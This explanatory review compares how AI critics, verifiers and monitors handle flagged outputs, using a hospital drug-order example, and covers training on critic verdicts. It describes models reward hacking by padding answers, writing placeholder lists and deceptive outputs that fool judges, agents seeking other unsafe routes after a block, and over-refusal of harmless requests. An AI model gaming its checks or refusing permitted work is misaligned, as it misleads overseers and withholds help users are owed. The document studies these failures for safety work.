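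A real hospital would meet this problem most often with new drugs and unusual patients. The AgentAuditor results in the first table probably understate it, because each memory came from the same collection as the test records, which made close precedents likely. A safer design would use a stored case only if it met a minimum similarity to the new one. The hospital could choose that minimum by testing the critic on cases left out of the database. When no stored case met it, the critic would judge the orders without precedents and tell the pharmacist that it had found no close match. The hospital could then add the pharmacist's decision and reasons to the database as a precedent for later cases.

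## What happens after an output is flagged

Even a correct flag does not guarantee a safe outcome. Suppose the critic correctly flags the sleeping tablet for the woman who has fallen twice. If the system deletes that order and lets the generator continue, the generator may order another drug that also raises her risk of falling. If the system cancels the whole set of orders, she gets no antibiotic for her pneumonia.

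A system can respond to a flag in four ways:

- It can block the flagged action and let the agent carry on. This works when the rest of the task doesn't depend on that action, but the agent may try to reach the same goal by another unsafe route.
- It can return the output for revision, with reasons. This works when the agent knows enough to correct the fault. It costs time and computation, and some errors persist through any number of rounds of feedback.
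- It can stop the task. This suits tasks that do little harm if they are left unfinished, but the user gets no result.
- It can refer the case to a person. This works when the person has the knowledge and time to examine it, and it uses up attention that other cases may need.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking and revision together in simulated customer service. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and changes the company's records with software tools. The test covered 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a reservation, and 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order.

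The agent broke the company's written rules if it changed a record before checking the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, or used details that did not come from the records.

Sah and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without any check. In the second, a planner chose the next step, an actor proposed an action, and a critic called the verifier approved or rejected the action before it took effect. The third added an explicit statement of the company's rules to the verifier's instructions. After a rejection, the actor received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 conversations.

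The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The same model played every role, including the verifier, so this was same-model review. Conversations could last up to 15 turns with GPT-OSS-20B and 30 with GLM-4-9B. Running every task three times produced 2,970 conversations.

The main measure was the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed both correctly and without a safety violation:

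safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks)

If an agent completes 22 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those, its safe success rate is 2%. An agent that refuses every request also scores badly, because it completes nothing. The table compares the agent working alone with a version that had a verifier with the rules. All figures are percentages of conversations.

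| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

In retail, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the unsafe actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, but almost none of the tasks ended both safely and correctly. The safe success rate was below 5% in every setting except one, where GLM-4-9B reached 5.3% on airline tasks with the more general verifier.

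A verifier that blocks most unsafe actions can still fail to protect a whole task, because one missed action is enough to make the task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the verifier blocks each with 94% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. After a rejection, the agents often tried other unsafe steps, and in nearly 85% of interventions they failed to find a safe alternative.

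The verifier also added processing work. With planning and review, the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as they did alone. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly for this extra work. The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues uses it for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

Allowing longer conversations did not solve the problem. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns to 5.2% with a limit of 30, and stayed at 5.2% with limits up to 80. Safe success remained close to zero. However, the same model completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment, which also had a 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of runs are not directly comparable because the simulated customer varies, but the difference seems large for that to explain.

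#### How much weight the result can bear

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, their lowest grade, which by their definition means that the true values are likely to differ substantially from the published ones. The evidence comes from one study of one kind of task, and the 94% and 5% figures have no confidence intervals. They mention two other benchmarks that show a similar gap between acting safely and completing tasks, but neither repeats the experiment.

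The paper's summary of the claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), also goes further than its results support. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to 4.7% with one. The experiment shows that blocking failed to make these agents both safe and useful, but it doesn't show that blocking made them worse.

The 94.1% figure also warrants some caution. Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of unsafe actions and in another as a share of conversations. Even with the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task but broke a rule in about a fifth of its retail conversations.

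Both models were also weak at the tasks themselves, completing fewer than 30% even when nothing stopped them from breaking the rules. Among the conversations with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or software errors, and 18.7% succeeded when there were rejections but no software errors. A stronger agent might recover much more often after a rejection, so the hospital shouldn't assume that 95% of its flagged tasks would fail.

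### Revision works better when a safe option exists

Revision worked in one of the airline conversations. A customer asked for a refund, claiming to have booked 10 hours earlier, but according to the records more than 24 hours had passed. The agent was about to pay when the verifier blocked the refund and explained the rule. The agent then told the customer why it could not pay and transferred the case to a person, a simple, safe alternative that the verifier's explanation had pointed to.

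Some systems supply the alternative themselves. Agent-C (Dantas et al.) checks an agent's action against formal rules while the model is still writing it, and steers the model to an action that complies. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. A safety measure therefore doesn't have to reduce task success. However, Agent-C needs rules that a program can test, so it could replace a dose above the hospital's limit but not work out which sleeping tablet suits a particular patient.

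Dantas and colleagues also suggest why blocking without an alternative may go badly. A rejection puts the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make mistakes, and each mistake can lead to another unfamiliar situation. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and mistakes don't affect later steps, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average in a 20-step task. If mistakes compound, the average can grow with the square of the task's length instead of in proportion to it. This is a hypothesis that none of the studies they reviewed tested directly.

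#### Warning or stopping a household agent

The review's contrasting case is a study called *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which compared warnings with stopping on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-4o mini, did chores in a simulated home. One typical danger is leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. Each step seems harmless, but the risk builds up over time.

For each task, Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs and reduced them to a few simple states, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen". They estimated the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often the agent did so. During a new run, a program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If the chance falls below a threshold, the program either stops the task or sends the agent a warning that prompts it to reconsider.

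| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the task | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the task | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the task | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the task | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%. With warnings, the agent completed 47.74% of the tasks, which is 80.4% of its original completion rate. Dantas and colleagues report the 80.4% as the completion rate. Stopping the agent at the most lenient threshold allowed about as many completions as warnings did, but twice as many unsafe runs.

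Wang and colleagues' table doesn't give the safe success rate, but its other figures limit what the rate could be. Without a monitor, the agent completed 59.38% of runs and 40.63% were unsafe, so at least 18.75% were both complete and safe. With the strictest stopping rule, the agent completed only 10.42% of runs, so the safe success rate can't have been higher than that. This rule therefore lowered the safe success rate while removing 94% of the unsafe runs. With warnings, the rate was between 33.67% and 47.74%, which could be higher or lower than without a monitor.

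Earlier warnings also bring more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the same method on a driving simulator, whose software is not a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. At 70%, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also flagged all the safe drives.

Dantas and colleagues also rate this evidence as very low in certainty, because it covers only two domains. It isn't directly comparable with the customer-service results, because the agents, tasks and definitions of safety all differ. The comparison within the household experiment is more informative, and it favours warning the agent over stopping it when some remaining risk is acceptable.

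### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also stop on its own when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios. Another language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, health records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

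Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin example, the agent under the first set sent the money to the first address. Under the second, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. Under the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

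A judge model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Giving models the option to quit, along with specific instructions, raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03. The option without those instructions raised safety by only 0.17. The table shows four of the models' scores without the option and with both the option and the specific instructions.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
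|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

The average loss in helpfulness is small partly because several open-weight models rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

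Even that probably understates how much work goes unfinished. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the tasks with almost no loss in helpfulness, perhaps because the judge's instructions asked for a clear explanation whenever the agent could not complete a request. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, so stopping to ask was often right, but an agent that quit this often on routine requests would be a nuisance.

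Adding the option to quit takes only a few sentences of instructions, and quitting suits irreversible actions. In the hospital, the generator could send the doctor a question about the falls instead of choosing a sleeping tablet. But the generator will quit only if it detects the problem, so quitting gives little protection against a drug interaction it never learned about.

### The reviewer's workload

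Referring flagged outputs to a person adds knowledge that the models may lack, but people have limited time. In the earlier example of 1,000 sets of drug orders, the critic flagged 65 sets, of which 16 were unsafe. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each flagged set would need about five and a half hours, or about 20 minutes per unsafe set. Reviewing all 1,000 sets would take about 83 hours, but a pharmacist who reviews only the flagged sets would never see the 4 unsafe sets that the critic accepted.

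The benefit depends on whether the pharmacist corrects the unsafe orders or approves them. If the pharmacist corrects all 16, only 4 of the 20 unsafe sets reach patients. If the pharmacist corrects half and approves the rest, 12 do. Three in four flags are false, so a busy reviewer may come to expect false flags and approve unsafe orders. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians at first left more than 35% of critical warnings unheeded. At that rate, the pharmacist would correct about 10 of the 16, and nearly half of the unsafe sets would still reach patients.

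The pharmacist should approve 49 of the 65 flagged sets, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The hospital could measure care more directly by adding test cases with known faults to the queue, counting how many the pharmacist corrects, and then removing them. It could also have a second pharmacist review some of the same sets without seeing the first one's decisions.

In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) tested how far more automatic review can reduce the number of replies referred to a person. They used GPT-5 to label 112 chatbot replies about self-harm as safe, unsafe or uncertain. A single agent referred an average of 17.2 replies per run. When the first agent could instead pass doubtful cases to agents for risk and legal review, the average fell to between 0.2 and 4.2, depending on how many times each agent voted.

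The number of unsafe replies that passed as safe rose from 0.2 per run to between 0.6 and 1.0, though this could be due to chance because the set contained only 44 unsafe replies. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to as much as 88%. The published counts imply that referrals were scored as wrong answers, which would mean much of this gain came from referring less. Before treating fewer referrals as an improvement, a hospital should separately count the unsafe replies that passed as safe.

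### Using confidence to decide what a person sees

A critic could decide the cases it is sure about and leave the rest to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence level a critic must reach to decide a case, so that its decisions agree with people's at a chosen rate. The critics in the paper compared two answers and picked the better one.

The simplest method is to use the judge's own confidence, but Jung and colleagues found that judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. They instead asked the judge for a verdict five times, each time showing it five examples of a different annotator's past preferences. The judge's confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer across the five attempts, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

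The developer then needs a calibration set, which consists of cases that people have already labelled. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. It keeps the lowest threshold it reaches before that limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.

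Suppose the hospital wants at least 90% agreement and the judge is confident enough on 300 calibration cases. If it disagrees with people on 20 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 6.7% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 24, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is above 10%, so the threshold fails. These limits use a 90% confidence level, so the guarantee has a 10% chance of failing because the calibration set was unrepresentative.

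To save money, Jung and colleagues started with a cheap model and passed a case to a stronger one only when the cheaper model's confidence was low. If the strongest model's confidence was also low, the system gave no verdict. The hospital would have to add its own step for sending those cases to a pharmacist.

On comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict in 55.7% of cases. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials with different calibration sets, in line with the theory. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every case, and met it in 42.0% of trials when its verdicts were accepted only if its own confidence was at least 90%. On comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 80%, the system gave a verdict in 79.1% of cases.

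The drawback is that, at the rate for summaries, a pharmacist would have 443 of every 1,000 sets of orders left to review, far more than the 65 that the critic flagged. Drug orders might be easier or harder to judge than summaries, so the hospital would need to measure the rate on its own orders.

The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. If the hospital changed its generator, began treating a different group of patients or introduced a new drug, it would need to collect new labels to restore the guarantee. Even then, the guarantee would only cover agreement with human judgments, which can be wrong.

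For safety, the hospital should limit the share of unsafe orders that the critic accepts without referring them, rather than aim for a given average agreement with the doctors. The critic that accepts everything agrees with the doctors on 98% of the earlier 1,000 sets, so it would satisfy a 95% guarantee while missing every unsafe order. Setting a limit on missed unsafe orders takes many more labels. To show with 90% confidence that the share is below 5%, the hospital would need the critic to catch or refer all of 45 unsafe orders in a row, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With 2% of orders unsafe, doctors would have to label about 2,250 sets to find that many.

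## Training a model on the verdicts of critics and databases

The hospital could keep correcting its generator's orders one set at a time, or it could use the verdicts to train the generator to write better ones. If the generator learned not to order sleeping tablets for patients who have fallen, the critic would have fewer unsafe orders to catch. But training also rewards any fault that the critic overlooks, so it may require a more accurate critic than reviewing orders does.

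### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several outputs for the same request, a checker scores each one, and a program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring outputs more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

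Suppose the generator writes four sets of orders for the woman with pneumonia, and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes orders like the first set more likely and orders like the last set less likely, then repeats the process with other patients.

If all four sets get the same score, the model learns nothing from that patient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives every output in a group the same score, as well as how often the judge is right. Ties are common when a checker can only accept or reject. If each output has a 10% chance of acceptance, the checker will reject all eight outputs in a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

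Developers usually add a penalty if the model moves too far from the original, to preserve its other abilities. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on a fixed collection of output pairs, with the better output in each pair labelled.

### Written principles and fixed rules

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train harmless models without human labels for harm. A model answers a request, then criticises and revises its answer using a written principle. The developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that better follows the principles. These choices replace human preferences in further training. If the comparing model doesn't recognise a danger, the danger doesn't affect its choice, so training doesn't discourage it.

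OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) split the judgement of an answer into smaller ones. A language model estimates the probability that the answer meets each of several narrow conditions, such as refusing the request. A formula then combines the probabilities into a reward, using weights that the developers fit to data.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) leave even less to the model, which only classifies features of the request and the answer, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight hand-written rules turn these features into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which answer is better. For example, refusing to give instructions on a sensitive topic counts as justified, but refusing a student's general question about the same topic does not.

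People can trace each training label to a rule, but the features behind the label can still be wrong or missing. On 200 requests that people had labelled, the model returned unusable classifications for eight, all harmful requests about self-harm. The method produces no training label in such cases. After training on 465 pairs, a model refused 85% of toxic requests, but also 41% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones.

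### Rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each request has its own list of criteria. A critic decides which ones an output meets, and the reward is usually their share of the total weight:

reward = (weight of the criteria met) / (weight of all criteria)

A mathematics problem with a known answer is a special case in which the rubric has only one criterion. Longer rubrics extend the method to medical advice and other work that no program can grade.

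The hospital's rubric might give a weight of 3 each to treating the pneumonia, choosing doses that suit the patient and avoiding drugs that could cause another fall, and a weight of 1 to explaining each choice. Orders that meet every criterion score 1, while otherwise identical orders with the sleeping tablet score 0.7. If the critic overlooks the falls, both sets score 1.

### Why a checker's mistakes matter more in training

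When a generator is trained on a critic's verdicts, the critic's mistakes affect what the generator writes, as well as which outputs are accepted at run time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets of orders are unsafe, and the critic misses 20% of the unsafe sets and flags 10% of the safe ones. It accepts 810 safe sets and 20 unsafe ones. If training left only the kinds of orders that the critic accepts, in the same proportions, 2.4% would be unsafe. This is much lower than the original 10%, but the critic would miss every remaining unsafe set, so its false acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 100%.

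The result is worse if a fault earns a higher score than sound work. When training fully balances the reward against the penalty for leaving the original model, the chance of each output is proportional to

(chance before training) × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 2% of orders contain a hidden fault but come with a long, reassuring explanation, so the critic scores them 1 and the sound orders 0.9. With β = 0.05, training raises the faulty share to 13%. With β = 0.02, it rises to 75%. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation of the checker.

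### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training a small open-weight model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. Either a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied the rubrics during training. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the outputs but did not influence the training.

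On answers from the untrained model, the weak critic agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10%. During training, the critic's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the critic's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

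With the stronger critic, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak critic made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both critics made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or discussed the right topic without making the specific point. For example, if the hospital's rubric asked for a dose and a reason, such a critic might accept the dose alone. A stronger critic is therefore an improvement, but its remaining mistakes may resemble the weaker one's.

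*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that quality can fall as well as level off. This study also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the scores from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while those from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the scores from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

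A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Claude's own errors could have changed along with the answers, but the placeholder lists suggest the decline was real.

### Rewards that count supported claims

Rewards based on database checks have similar weaknesses. The simplest such reward is the share of an output's claims that the retrieved records support. A treatment plan with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95%, but the single sentence "warfarin thins the blood" scores 100%.

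*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reduces the advantage of short answers by dividing the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. The sentence now scores 1/2, or 50%, and the plan 19/21, or 90%. But adding 20 true, irrelevant claims raises the plan's score to 39/41, or 95%, without correcting its error. In an early experiment, a model asked about a particular immigration lawyer gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law.

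To discourage this, they added a reward for relevance, which the model earns if a judge prefers its answer to the original model's. They also tested a reward for detail that grows with the number of supported claims. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last column is based on GPT-4o's comparisons of the answers with the original model's.

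| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Support, relevance and much more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for support and detail had the highest share of supported claims but gave the least helpful answers, because it padded them with general facts. Replacing detail with relevance in the training lowered accuracy a little but made the answers slightly more helpful than the original model's. No people checked these results. Training and testing used versions of the same claim checker, so some of the gain in accuracy may be specific to that checker.

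### Rewards for avoiding contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) set the reward to 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the output and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Because there is no partial credit, adding true facts to an answer can't make up for an error.

With another model of 8 billion parameters, this reduced the share of incorrect claims in longer answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly left out false ones. On one set of short questions, the model answered about 20 in every 100 correctly and 71 incorrectly before training. Afterward, it answered 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and declined the other 55.

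The model's score on a standard test of helpfulness stayed about the same (54.7 before and 53.9 after), while training on the share of supported claims lowered it to 42.2. The score may have held steady partly because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when any general test score fell by more than 10%. They don't explain how the comparison model could lose 23% under the same rule.

Declining a question always earns the full reward, so attempting an answer can never earn more. The model keeps answering only because training also penalizes it for diverging from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a weak penalty in one test, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

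Rewarding the absence of contradictions also favours subjects that the database does not cover. If the hospital used the interaction list to train its generator this way, the generator could learn to prefer new drugs that the list doesn't yet include. Rewarding only supported claims would instead discourage new drugs, even suitable ones.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for factual accuracy, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same model, none substantially improved its results on a common set of tests.

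One method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but only because it answered in a few words and made 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Another, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average than declining only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. This gives the model some incentive to answer, but every run that used the released learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of training ended with the model refusing to answer.

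These results don't refute the original papers, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and with less computation than its developers had used. For the method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, they ran a tenth of the original training, and the reward hardly changed. They did find that this reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, but that was about the lowest share among the methods that gave full answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model could exploit this reward than that the trained model did.

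They also compared the claim checker's verdicts with those of two people on 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on these verdicts would discourage a model from making many true claims, especially obscure ones that a search doesn't easily confirm.

### Remedies

Several of the more successful remedies combine signals with different weaknesses, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did with support and relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes rewarding an answer both for making true claims and for covering a checklist of relevant facts, which would keep a model from gaining reward by giving very short answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which exact checks for problems with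 known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. The hospital could check doses and drug pairs against its database and grade the rest with a rubric.

Yang and colleagues instead left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. Suppose an output leads its group by 4 points, and training ignores each criterion half the time. A lead that comes from one criterion becomes either 0 or 4, while a lead that comes from four criteria worth 1 point each usually stays between 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, but the signal from the single criterion is twice as noisy, which may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

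The table shows Claude's scores for their largest model, in per cent.

| Share of criteria left out | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since even the model trained on the full science rubric peaked about 10 points above the best alternative's later average. Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates the peak slightly, but not by 10 points. To know when to stop, a developer needs a second measure of quality, because the training critic's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

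Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes little compute and needs no second critic. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at around the same time as the panel's score. The method worked in all four of their main runs, but they had only one run of each kind.

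A fresh critic can fail as the second measure, because a model can learn tricks that also work on critics it wasn't trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained by judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to score well with a separate, stronger judge by writing deceptive outputs. These outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark. The paper recommends updating judges during development and combining several of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a critic to study how models learn to exploit them. It describes changing rubrics and explicit penalties for bad behaviour as partial remedies.

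Human ratings of outputs at regular points during training would be a better test, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues collected them. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their panel with medical and science experts, and found agreement similar to that between experts. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without knowing which model or training step each came from. The judge's rankings agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers' agreed with one another, but the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. A single agreement figure for all the responses can't show whether agreement worsened during training.

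The hospital could have pharmacists rate a fresh sample of orders at several points in training and keep those ratings out of the reward. A random sample would contain few unsafe orders, so the hospital should include many orders for frail patients and others for whom mistakes are likely. If the critic's score rises while the pharmacists find more unsafe orders, the hospital should stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.

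### Dangers that the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect critic can't reward qualities that its rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having their panel compare answers from before and after training with the stronger critic. The panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and relevance by 1.10.

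The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. This is a serious problem for safety, because "recommend nothing harmful to this patient" is about what to avoid, and nobody can list every harmful recommendation.

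*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about new tasks. The experiment used 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Plaut trained four open-weight models on half the tasks, using pairs of attempts that a language-model evaluator had scored differently for safety. A different evaluator then scored the models on the other half.

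Safety improved greatly on the held-out tasks, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. The safer models were generally less helpful, even when Plaut trained them for both qualities at once.

This is fairly good evidence that models can learn more than the quirks of a single evaluator and apply what they learn to unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't show that they learn to avoid kinds of danger that nobody listed. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, and both evaluators worked from a prepared list of each task's risks, so a danger missing from the list might not have affected the scores. The hospital could test this more directly by removing every mention of falls from the rubric and training cases, then having pharmacists check whether the trained generator still avoids sleeping tablets for patients who have fallen.
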